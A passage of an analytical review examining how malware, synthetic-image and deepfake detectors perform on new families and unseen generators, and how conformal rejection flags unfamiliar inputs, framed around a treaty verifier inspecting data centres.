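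Joyce and colleagues are probably right that new families are harder to detect, but novelty can't account for the whole drop in PR-AUC from 0.997 to 0.899. Malware made up half of the full test but only 0.9% of the new-family test, which lowers PR-AUC by itself. A classifier that caught 94.5% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate in both tests would have a precision of 99% in the full test and 46% in the new-family test. A fair comparison would score 2,709 files from known families against the same benign files. Joyce and colleagues don't report that comparison or a detection rate for the new families at a fixed false-alarm rate.

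### Files that about 70 products missed

EMBER2024 also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. When the products scanned the same files again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one.

The classifier did worse on files that no antivirus product had caught than on files from new families. Its PR-AUC on the uncaught files was only 0.572, below its score for new families. The mix of files can't explain the lower score, because malware made up 2% of this test, more than twice its share in the new-family test, and a higher share of malware raises PR-AUC. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix, fell from 0.997 on the full test to 0.954. This means the chance that a random innocent file scores higher than a random malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

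When Joyce and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each file format, the PR-AUC was 0.85 for .NET programs (a type of Windows program), 0.47 for 64-bit Windows programs and 0.24 for Android apps. But a classifier trained on all formats scored 0.76 on the same Android apps, so the low Android score was due to the classifier as well as the malware.

These files are not necessarily new. Joyce and colleagues drew them from all 64 weeks, so many may be as old as the training data, and some may belong to families that the classifier had trained on. The test measures how well a classifier handles evasive files, whether or not they are new. The 6,315 files also don't show how common such evasion is, because Joyce and colleagues capped the number of ordinary files per week but gathered as many evasive ones as they could.

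A more basic problem is that the labels miss some malware. Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if no product flags it when they check again at least 30 days after upload. Malicious files that every product still misses are therefore labeled benign, and the dataset's evasive malware includes only files that were eventually detected. If the classifier correctly flagged one of the missed files, the test would count it as a false alarm. TESSERACT has the same weakness. In the original 2018 paper, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues assume that the antivirus labels are right, though they note earlier research in which products changed their verdicts over time.

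Nobody can measure this gap from the dataset. A treaty verifier's list of past violations would have the same gap, probably worse, because no group of 70 independent inspectorates would re-examine every data centre a month later.

### From the sandbox to real machines

Unlike the EMBER2024 classifier, which examines files without running them, the detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested watch what a program does. The tests used traces, or records of program behaviour, that a security company had collected from customers' Windows machines in over 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The company's earlier checks had not settled whether these programs were malicious, so Kaya and colleagues relabelled them using later VirusTotal results. This gave them about 900 malicious programs and 25,000 innocent ones, with around a million traces. For comparison, they gathered traces of programs from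 the same era that had run in two commercial sandboxes.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detectors trained and tested on sandbox traces caught about 95% of malware. The best detector trained on sandbox traces caught about 17% of malware on real machines. Training on traces from real machines raised this to about 49%.

The programs on real machines were harder to classify than those in the sandbox test, and they also ran in a different environment. To separate these effects, Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox malware to match the mix of families on real machines. The table gives detection rates for their best-performing type of detector.

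| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox traces | Sandbox traces, usual malware | 93.2% |
| Sandbox traces | Sandbox traces, harder mix of malware | 63.2% |
| Real-machine traces | Real-machine traces | 49.5% |
| Sandbox traces | Real-machine traces | 16.7% |

The harder mix of samples lowers the detector's performance by 30 percentage points. The change of environment lowers it by another 46.5 points if the detector trained in a sandbox, but only 13.7 if it trained on real machines. Harder samples therefore explain roughly two-fifths of the total loss for the sandbox-trained detector and about two-thirds for the one trained on real machines.

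This division is approximate because, even when the mix of families is matched, the files within each family may not be equally hard to detect. Some of the loss attributed to the environment may therefore come from harder files. The detector trained on traces from real machines had only about 500 malicious programs to learn from, compared with 46,000 in the larger sandbox collection. Training it on all the available traces instead of half raised detection from 41% to 46%. More data would probably help, though Kaya and colleagues doubt that it would close the gap.

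Much of the extra difficulty came from malware that fitted no known family. It made up 24% of the malware on real machines and 5% in the sandbox collection, and even in the sandbox the detector caught only 38% of it. Researchers often leave borderline files out of their tests, which can easily make a detector look better than it is. When Kaya and colleagues left them out, the detection rate on real machines rose from 49.5% to 66.9%.

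The environment matters because a sandbox affects the traces recorded in it. In one sandbox, a file name containing "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the programs' traces, and all of those programs were malware. This apparently reflected the software installed on that sandbox. On real machines, none of the programs with this feature were malicious. Malware that recognises a sandbox also tends to quit early, so the detectors learned to treat very short traces as suspicious, which does not help on customers' machines. Even moving from one sandbox to the other lowered detection from 94% to 70%.

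Kaya and colleagues chose better training samples and trained detectors to favour features shared across environments, but this raised the two real-machine results to only 22% and 52%. They also tried rejecting unfamiliar programs, which did not help enough.

The data come from a single company's customers in 2018, and the test set had only about 400 malicious programs. Kaya and colleagues also picked their best models by performance on the test sets, so the published rates are, if anything, a little high. The 49% detection rate applies only to malware that reaches this detector, which is the last of several stages. If the earlier stages stop 95% of malware, for example, and the last catches 49% of the rest, the whole system stops about 97%. But an attacker who designs a program to pass the earlier stages, as a state hiding a violation would, faces only the last one.

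### Detection rules written by a language model

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that detectors fail on new malware because they learn the wrong things from malware's behaviour, rather than because behaviour is a poor guide. Saul, Chia and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model from Google, to read sandbox reports and write detection rules.

The language model picked out suspicious behaviours in each known malicious program and turned each one into a rule that a computer can check. It wrote 13,998 rules from the 4,307 malicious programs in the training month. Saul and colleagues discarded every rule that flagged even one of 7,006 innocent programs or failed technical checks, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules with similar names, since many described the same behaviour. A program that matches no rule passes, one that matches more than six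 groups is flagged, and the language model decides the cases in between.

Discarding bad rules was essential. When the language model judged reports by itself, it caught 96% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of innocent programs. In one case it flagged an innocent program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule based on that behaviour flagged 158 of the 7,006 innocent programs, so the filter removed the rule. A one-off judgement is much harder to check this way.

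Saul and colleagues fixed the rules using malware first seen by September 2019 and tested them on the following 12 months. They compared the rules with decision trees of the kind Joyce and colleagues used, which were trained on the same programs but only on features visible without running them. The table shows the share of malware that each method missed in five of the months. A family counts as new if it was absent from the training data.

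| Month | Trees: known families | Trees: new families | Rules and model: known families | Rules and model: new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| January 2020 | 3.8% | 34.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| April 2020 | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| July 2020 | 11.1% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 3.4% | 16.8% |

One month after training, the trees missed half of the malware from new families and under 4% of the malware from known ones. EMBER2024 lacks a figure of this kind. The result also varies a lot from month to month. New families made up only about 3% of the malware in October 2019, or roughly 130 files, so one or two large families could change the result.

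The rules missed less of the malware from new families than the trees did in 11 of the 12 months. Some of that advantage may come from a looser setting, because the rules and the model together wrongly flagged 0.24% of innocent programs on average, while the trees flagged 0.10%. The looser setting less easily explains the difference on families the trees had trained on, where by the last month the trees missed 15% of malware and the rules missed 3%.

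Saul and colleagues think the rules last longer because malware authors change a file's size or layout during routine updates, whereas inventing a new way to survive a restart or hide files takes real work. The rules caught one program that the trees missed. It came from a family that first appeared four months after training, but it shared behaviours with three older families.

Neurlux, an earlier neural network that Saul and colleagues trained on the same kind of reports, did slightly better than the rules for the first six months and worse for the last six, so behavioural data alone does not explain the rules' performance. Saul and colleagues suggest that a language model would not write a rule treating the name Spotify as a sign of malware, because it has already learned that Spotify is a music service. This is a guess, but it fits Kaya and colleagues' findings on the features that ordinary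 training picks up.

The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the trees, the rules and the language model's own verdict. It caught 96.4% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.03% of harmless programs, while the trees alone caught 93.6% and wrongly flagged 0.10%. Trident also did about as well as trees retrained every month on newly labelled files. This is encouraging for a verifier, who may have to use the same detector for years without updating it.

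The language model may have read about these very programs, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and the model's training data run to January 2025. Saul and colleagues checked this with malware first seen in 2026. They generated new rules from 4,307 programs and tested them on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% that rules alone caught on the older data, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the earlier result. But they don't describe splitting the 2026 programs by date or by family, so the check is not a test on new families. They also had no innocent programs from 2026, so the new rules' false alarm rate on current software is unknown.

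Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more. Kaya and colleagues regard that delay as unacceptable for a program that a user is waiting to open. The rules mostly failed on programs whose reports were very short, often because the program had crashed or had detected the sandbox and done nothing. The malware authors in the test had never seen the rules. An attacker who had seen them could try to avoid the listed behaviours, and the experiment did not estimate how hard that would be.

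### Malware written with AI

If language models let attackers produce new kinds of malware quickly, results from 2018 or 2020 would be a poor guide to current risks. The best count so far is in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), which analysed 405 malware samples with some link to AI. These ranged from programs that merely imitate an AI brand to code that a language model wrote and programs that use a model while they run. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines running the endpoint security product of the company behind the report, and the company's products blocked every sample that customers encountered. About 97% of the samples existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions.

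McBroom works for Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells the security products that did the blocking. The company has an interest in reporting that its existing products are enough, but it also has an unusually direct view of what reaches its customers.

The bigger limitation is that anyone counting such malware can include only samples that somebody has already found and connected to AI, as these 405 were. The count would miss programs that a language model wrote but that look like ordinary code, as well as any that no product has yet flagged.

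Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, takes the count as evidence that AI has not made malware more successful. That conclusion depends on whether 3% is low, which is hard to say without knowing what share of ordinary malware samples reach customers' machines.

McBroom explains the blocking by arguing that AI changes how people write malicious code but not what the code does when it runs, so detectors that watch behaviour still work. This agrees with the Trident results, where behaviours lasted longer than the details of individual files. The explanation would no longer be reassuring if attackers began using AI to find new behaviours instead of rewriting programs that behave in known ways.

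## Images and video from generators the detector has not seen

Malware has to do something on a victim's computer, and the Trident results suggest that its behavior changes more slowly than what its files look like. A synthetic image only has to look right, so developers can remove the technical traces that detectors look for without making the generator less useful. They often do so by accident while improving image quality. Very few of these traces, if any, stay the same across generators.

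### The traces a generator leaves

Many generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to the size of the finished image. The simplest way to double a row of brightness values is to copy each one, so 10, 14, 13 becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 13, 13. The differences between neighbours are then 0, 4, 0, −1, 0, so every second one is zero. Later steps blur this pattern but usually leave some of it. NPR, a detector that appears in several of the tests below, looks for such relationships between neighbouring pixels.

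Enlargement also produces the repeating pattern that shows up in frequency plots of GAN images. Suppose a generator enlarges a row by inserting a zero after each value and then smoothing the result. If X(f) is the old row's content at frequency f, in cycles per pixel, then before smoothing the new row's content is

Y(f) = X(2f).

X repeats at every whole number, so Y(1/2) = X(1) = X(0). The row's overall brightness, which belongs at frequency zero, therefore also appears at the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. An ideal smoothing filter would remove this copy, but generators learn their filters from examples, and these filters tend to leave a little of it.

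Stable Diffusion and similar systems work on a compressed version of the image and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The decoder leaves traces whatever the picture shows, and two generators with the same decoder leave the same traces. Figures collected by Shuai and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right 99.7% of the time on a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small revision that kept the decoder, but 52.0% of the time on a test with BigGAN, an older and very different design.

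A new architecture can change all of these traces. Enlarging the grid by a different factor changes the spacing of the repeating pattern, and a new decoder leaves a different residue. A model that builds its image in blocks may instead leave faint marks at the block edges. A detector trained to recognize a two-pixel pattern may therefore not detect a sixteen-pixel one.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that many detectors depend on fine detail that better generators imitate and that resizing or compression removes. Social networks routinely resize and compress what people post, so detectors have less of this detail to use where most people encounter fakes.

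### A benchmark that detectors have nearly solved

In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, which describes a detector they trained on ProGAN images. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image-processing network.) Ojha and colleagues later used this detector to show how "real" becomes a detector's default answer. Shuai and colleagues list the 2020 detector's accuracy as 100.0% on ProGAN, 70% to 92% on five other GANs, and 54% to 66% on seven sets of diffusion images and one set from DALL-E. Guessing would give 50%.

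When the same design is trained on a diffusion model, it fails on other generators instead. After training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it scored 96.3% on that generator, but 52.8% on Midjourney and 46.8% on BigGAN.

Newer detectors do far better on the old benchmark. Shuai and colleagues built one that suppresses information about what an image shows. They also trained it only on ProGAN, and it averaged 97.3% across the whole benchmark and scored at least 91.9% on every diffusion set. This is real progress, but the benchmark's newest generators date from around 2022, and researchers have spent years choosing designs partly by how well they score on it. The people who design detectors are therefore already familiar with these generators, even though the training data doesn't include them.

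### Thirty-three newer generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran a harder test, with 25,258 images from 33 generators, including several released in 2025 and 2026. They compared each generator's images with five collections of 1,000 real photographs each and averaged the results so that no single collection could dominate.

The researchers' own detector, FOX, builds on DINOv3, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. They trained a small add-on and a classifier using 360,000 synthetic images, 98.4% of them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the existing detectors they also tested, B-Free had the highest average AUC. Accuracy in the table uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

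| Generator | B-Free accuracy | B-Free AUC | FOX accuracy | FOX AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 98.9% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Veo 3 (video) | 81.3% | 0.94 | 94.3% | 0.99 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 92.9% | 0.97 | 89.3% | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 77.0% | 0.93 | 79.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1% | 0.73 | 76.3% | 0.91 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.2% | 0.67 | 72.9% | 0.95 |
| Firefly | 98.6% | 1.00 | 58.7% | 0.90 |
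| FLUX.2 Klein | 51.2% | 0.45 | 53.8% | 0.54 |

FOX and B-Free both lose a lot of accuracy on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, but for different reasons. If the scores of real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, FOX's AUC of 0.949 implies an accuracy of about 88% at the best threshold. So roughly 12 points of its 27-point fall come from scores that separate real from fake images less well, and 15 from a threshold that no longer fits. B-Free's AUC of 0.668 implies only about 62% even at the best threshold, so moving its threshold would recover almost nothing.

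Firefly, Adobe's generator, shows the threshold problem more clearly. FOX ranks its images fairly well and still gets only 58.7% of its verdicts right.

FOX had an AUC of 0.54 on images from FLUX.2 Klein, which is close to guessing, so no threshold would make it reliable for that generator. An older detector, DeFake, had an AUC of 0.87 on the same images, although its average over all 33 generators was lower than FOX's (0.85 against 0.96). Nobody could have known beforehand that DeFake would be the better detector for this generator, and FOX's failure can't be seen from its high average.

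A generator's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect, although newer generators were harder on average. B-Free scored 96.9% on the recent Seedream 5.0 and 72.3% on the older Recraft v3. But FOX's mean AUC was 0.961 over all 33 generators and 0.934 over the 14 released after December 2024. For DINO-MAC, another detector built on DINOv3, the means were 0.915 and 0.856.

The test is also less strict than it sounds, because some of the 33 unseen generators are closely related to ones used in training. Giakoumoglou and colleagues kept the exact versions out of training, but the training images include 2,694 from GPT-Image-1, the predecessor of GPT-Image-1.5. Nano Banana Pro belongs to Google's Gemini family, which supplied nearly all of the training fakes. FOX's poor accuracy on GPT-Image-1.5 is more worrying because the detector had trained on some images from its predecessor.

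One of their side experiments is directly relevant to how a verifier should prepare. They saved copies of the detector at intervals during training and compared two ways of choosing which to keep. When they chose by performance on held-back images from the training collection, the chosen copy had an AUC of 0.999 on those images and 0.950 on five generators from an older benchmark. When they chose by performance on Chameleon, a separately collected set of images, the chosen copy had the same 0.999 on the held-back images and 0.997 on the five generators. DINOv3, the underlying vision model, scored 0.988 with no add-on, so the detector chosen the first way handled new generators worse than the unmodified model.

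In-house results couldn't show which of these versions was best. Choosing well required labelled examples from outside the training collection. An inspectorate would have to produce those examples or get them from somebody else before signing.

### The same figure from two generators

A weakness of this comparison is that the pictures also differ in subject, size and style. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, come closer to changing only the generator. They took 72,965 scientific figures from openly licensed papers and used language models to write a detailed description of each. Two generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, then drew new versions. The collection has a version from each generator for 50,379 of the originals.

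Hu and colleagues converted all the images to one file format, matched their sizes, cropped blank margins and simplified the colours in diagrams. They also kept all figures from the same paper together when dividing the data, so a detector couldn't score well by recognising a paper it had trained on.

They then trained Effort, a recent detector based on CLIP, on the Nano Banana figures. Its accuracy was 97.57% when the fakes came from that generator and 28.40% when they came from GPT-Image-1.5. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the detector was probably calling most of the GPT figures real. Subject matter, file format and size were nearly constant, so the change of generator is the most plausible cause. This result covers one detector and one pair of generators, and another pair might have more in common.

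Hu and colleagues also tested nine detectors as their developers had released them, with no training on scientific figures. The detectors accepted between 89% and 100% of the real figures but flagged only 0.2% to 15% of the fakes. One of them, Effort, flagged under 1% of the fakes, although it averages 90.1% accuracy on the photographs and artwork of an older benchmark. The subject matter changed along with the generator, and simplifying the colours may have erased some traces, so the result doesn't show how much the new generators alone reduced detection.

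### Fakes that people actually shared

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) gathered material that people had come across in 2024 and suspected was fake, whereas laboratory tests use fakes that researchers made or collected for the purpose. Most of the material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media, and from posts flagged by users of the social network X. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

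Seven people labelled the items. They looked for each item's original source or a report on it by a fact-checking organisation. If they found neither, they examined the item for signs of AI. They dropped any item they couldn't label.

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, relative to each detector's AUC on the data its own developers had used. An AUC near 1 that falls by 48% ends near 0.5, the level of random guessing, so the detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake. The audio and image figures match the individual detectors' published scores, but the published scores for video show a fall of about 41%.

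| Detector | Medium | AUC on original tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fakes missed | Real items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 50% | 31% |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 66% | 33% |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 56% | 39% |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 49% | 63% |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 61% | 36% |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0% | 100% |
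| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 99% |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 13% | 83% |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 71% | 22% |

Two other detectors, which compare a video's sound with its picture, did no better. Their AUCs were 0.58 and 0.42, down from between 0.84 and 0.98 on earlier datasets.

### How much of the fall comes from new generators

The last column of the table is the best evidence that new generators can't explain the whole fall. A new generator changes only the fakes, yet the nine detectors flagged 56% of real items on average, as well as missing 41% of fakes. DistilDIRE flagged 83% of real images here, but it can't have flagged many in its original test data, where its precision was 0.99. Something other than the generator must have caused those false alarms, such as compression, language, subject matter or the way the researchers chose the items.

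That last possibility is plausible because every item in the collection had struck someone as suspicious, so the real ones are probably odder than typical photographs and recordings. A detector running on everything people post would face an easier mix.

The sink-class explanation also doesn't account for every result in the table. UFD, the CLIP-based detector of Ojha and colleagues, labeled nearly everything fake, the opposite of the failure they had described in older detectors. Under unfamiliar conditions, a detector can apparently fail in either direction.

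Chandra and colleagues looked for traits that went with errors. GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and training on part of the new collection narrowed the gap to 5.4%. This looks like an effect of new generators, but the two detectors averaged only about 56% accuracy on the whole video collection. Unless diffusion videos were very common, the detectors must have done badly on the other videos too.

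Other traits mattered as much or more. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17.4% lower on videos with changes to something other than a face. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that the face is the part to examine.

For audio, Chandra and colleagues analysed only detectors they had retrained on the new material. These were 7.2% less accurate on languages other than English. With background music, they were 17.9% less accurate and missed many more fakes. Retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate when text covered part of the picture.

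These figures can't be added up because they overlap: one recording may be in Portuguese and also have music. Many errors also had no trait that a person could identify. Only 5% of the image errors involved text, for example. The analysis has no category for compression, the most likely invisible cause of errors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark by the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors, so compression probably had some effect here.

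Face-swapping research separates the effect of new methods from the effect of unfamiliar footage more cleanly. DF40 is a 2024 dataset of fakes made by 40 methods. Part of it applies newer face-swapping methods to material from FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset on which many detectors train, so tests on that part pair new methods with familiar footage. The table compares them with tests on five other datasets, where the footage is unfamiliar too. Shuai and colleagues compiled the figures, which are average AUCs for whole videos.

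| Detector | Six new methods, familiar footage | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CDFA | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| ProDet | 0.839 | 0.874 |
| CLIP, retrained | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Effort | 0.948 | 0.918 |
| Shuai and colleagues' detector | 0.978 | 0.945 |

The performance of CDFA and ProDet, both from 2024, fell more on new face-swapping methods than on new footage. The two strongest detectors did worse on new footage, and the best of them fell to 0.883 on DFDC, a large dataset. Detectors therefore seem to have improved more on new methods than on new footage. The comparison is rough because the five other datasets also contain methods that FaceForensics++ lacks.

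These tests don't support a single percentage for the share of detector failures due to new generators. A change of generator alone can ruin a detector, as it did with the scientific figures. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, new generators probably caused many of the missed fakes and none of the false alarms. A treaty verifier's detector may likewise fail because an operator invented a new disguise, or because the data centre runs permitted work that nobody recorded when the detector was built.

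### Commercial tools and forensic analysts

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors in the versions available in December 2024, without showing the companies the data. The highest accuracy was 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, although a supplementary table lists an image detector with 86%.

The audio result probably overstates how well the detectors work. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The labels therefore partly reflect the output of the same kind of product the test was meant to evaluate.

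The image detector with 82% accuracy caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of its alarms were correct. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%, much lower than that of any open-source detector tested. But 61% of the images in the collection were fake. If only 1% were fake, about 40% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes support the finding that detectors do worse on material in circulation than on academic datasets.

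Chandra and colleagues conclude that commercial tools fall short of forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or more. They estimated that figure from a recheck of a tenth of the labels, in which the team leader disagreed with 6.6% of the labels for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. This could overstate the analysts' accuracy, because the leader and the analyst can both be wrong about an item and the team had already removed the items it found too hard. The analysts could also search the web for the original, while the detectors had only the file, so the comparison mostly shows the value of looking up where an item came from.

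### Better tuning, with examples of the new fakes

Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on part of their collection to see whether this would fix the failures. The best video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and that of P3, the best audio detector, rose from 0.58 to 0.92. The image detectors barely improved. (The paper gives two AUCs for the image detector NPR after retraining, 0.73 and 0.55, and the lower one fits the text better.) Chandra and colleagues suggested that there were too few images to learn from and that detection may need new kinds of model.

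Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, showed that the images were sufficient to train a detector nearly as accurate as the commercial product. They used the approach of Ojha and colleagues, a simple classifier on top of a general vision model, which had scored 63% in the earlier test, where calling every image fake would have scored 61%. They trained on 60% of the images, tried 54 combinations of model, starting weights and training settings, and tested the best ones on the remaining 40%. Their top detector reached 81% accuracy and an AUC of 0.89, compared with 82% accuracy for the commercial product. It could also detect over 30% of the fakes in the test images without flagging any real ones.

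Some of the reported weakness of open-source image detectors therefore came from poor tuning. But Castaneda and colleagues trained and tested on parts of the same collection, so both parts came from the same websites and year, and presumably from many of the same generators. Their result shows what a defender can do with about a thousand labelled examples of the new fakes, but it gives very little evidence of how well detectors would work on fakes from a generator released the following year.

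Their advice on training also conflicts with the results for FOX. Castaneda and colleagues got better scores by retraining the whole vision model than by leaving it fixed. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that even light retraining, if it ran for the full schedule, lowered the AUC on unseen generators from 0.988 to 0.976. Both findings could hold if retraining fits a detector more closely to the fakes it trains on, making it better at detecting similar fakes but worse at detecting different ones. A defender who expects regular samples of new fakes should therefore probably retrain more heavily than one who has to finalize the detector in advance.

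### Human viewers as a fallback

If software fails on a new generator, people can still judge the images themselves, but most aren't very good at it. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz run by Microsoft and found that the players were right 62% of the time. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying this probably overstates what people can do now, since generators have improved.

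Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* reports an earlier experiment with much higher accuracy, in which people correctly judged about five images in six. Their accuracy varied widely with how complex the scene was, what kinds of distortion it contained and how long they looked. The two studies used different images, so the gap may be due more to the choice of images than to the viewers.

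Trained viewers rely on lists of typical mistakes. When the Deepfake-Eval-2024 labellers couldn't trace an image, they followed written rules to look for at least three signs of AI, such as waxy skin, merged fingers, misspelled text or an implausible scene. Such a list describes what past generators got wrong, so it has the same weakness as a trained detector. Tracing an image to its source avoids this problem, and a watermark or digital signature can make tracing quicker. But tracing takes a person's time and works only when the original, or a reliable account of it, still exists.

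## Flagging inputs that resemble nothing known

A verifier who can't predict the next disguise could still set a detector to flag any recording that resembles nothing in its training data. The detector then labels each recording "innocent", "attack" or "unfamiliar". Unfamiliar recordings go to a person or a slower test, so flagging them helps only if they include many of the new attacks and are few enough to examine.

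The simplest approach is to withhold a verdict whenever the classifier's score is close to the threshold. This misses many new attacks, because they can still get confident scores. For example, a classifier that sorts malware into families usually gives each family a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1 even for a file that belongs to none of them. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, trained such a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and ran it on 509 files from an eighth, Tracur. The classifier assigned 358 of them to the Vundo family and nearly all the rest to two versions of another family, Kelihos, sometimes with a probability above 0.5.

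Researchers call the harder task open-set recognition: sorting inputs into known classes while also recognising those that belong to none.

### Conformal rejection, step by step

In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) adapted a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches a confidence level to each prediction. After the classifier picks a class, Transcend compares the input with known members of that class and rejects the classification if the input fits unusually poorly. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) set out the theory behind Transcend and built a faster version called Transcendent.

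The method needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less an input resembles known members of the class. One option is the input's distance from the class average. The method also needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. The p-value of a new input is the share of calibration cases in the chosen class that are at least as strange:

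p = (number of calibration cases with a score at least as high as the new input's) / (number of calibration cases).

Suppose a classifier has labelled three new power recordings from a data centre as innocent. The verifier has ten calibration recordings of permitted work, with nonconformity scores (invented for this example) of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. The verifier rejects any verdict with a p-value below 0.15.

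| New recording | Score | Calibration recordings at least as strange | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | Innocent |
| B | 1.2 | 2 | 0.2 | Innocent |
| C | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | Unfamiliar |

This rule will reject about 18% of innocent recordings if they come from the same mix as the ten calibration recordings. A new innocent recording is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the order of strangeness, and the rule rejects it in the top two, a rate of 2/11. To bring this down to 1%, the verifier would need at least 99 calibration recordings, and with exactly 99 it could reject only inputs stranger than all of them.

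There is no similar calculation for attacks. The guarantees of conformal prediction hold only if new cases come from the same mix as the old ones and belong to known classes. A new attack meets neither condition. Barbero and colleagues treat a low p-value as a sign that the conditions have failed. This is reasonable, but a new attack may not produce a low p-value.

Whether Transcendent flags a new attack depends on the nonconformity score. For the Android detector Drebin, Transcendent uses closeness to the boundary between malicious and innocent apps, so it treats the apps nearest the boundary as the strangest. A new attack that lands far on the innocent side would look like a very typical innocent app, and Transcendent would accept the wrong verdict. The same could easily happen with the image detectors that treat "real" as the default class. A score based on distance from the average innocent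 case might expose such an attack, if the measured features differ at all.

Transcend sets a separate threshold for each class. Barbero and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds on the calibration data and chose the one that gave the best F1 on the accepted cases while rejecting fewer than 15% of all cases.

### How well rejection worked on newer malware

Jordaney trained the Drebin detector on apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 4,500 malicious and 4,500 innocent apps from a collection that runs to 2014. On its own, Drebin caught 36% of the malware. Transcend set aside, for someone to examine, 2,386 malicious apps that Drebin would have missed and only 241 innocent ones. Drebin's detection rate on the remaining apps was 76%. It still caught the same 1,610 malicious apps, so the rate rose only because Transcend had set aside malware that Drebin missed.

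Barbero and colleagues think this test was too easy, because joining two separate collections made the newer malware stand out. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, was 697 between the training and test malware, versus an average of 190 in their own data, where the drift was natural.

Transcendent was trained and calibrated on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. Its single-split version holds back part of the training data once for calibration. Its ten-split version does this ten times with different parts and takes a majority vote. With the ten-split version, the AUT for F1 rose from 0.48 on all apps to 0.95 on the apps it accepted. With the single-split version, it rose from 0.44 to 0.76. Rejecting apps by the classifier's own probabilities instead raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53 with ten splits, and slightly lowered it with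 a single split.

These gains are large, but they are measured without the rejected apps. For the single-split version, Barbero and colleagues report an F1 of zero on rejected apps and conclude that the detector would have misclassified all of them. F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a detector correctly passes, so a score of zero shows only that the detector would have caught none of the rejected malware.

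Many of the apps Transcendent rejected must have been benign. It rejected about 26 apps a day, while the collection averages about 140 apps a day, of which 14 are malicious. Even if it had rejected every malicious app, about a dozen of the daily rejections would have been benign. Drebin wrongly flags only about two apps a day in nearly identical data, so it would probably have classified most of those dozen correctly.

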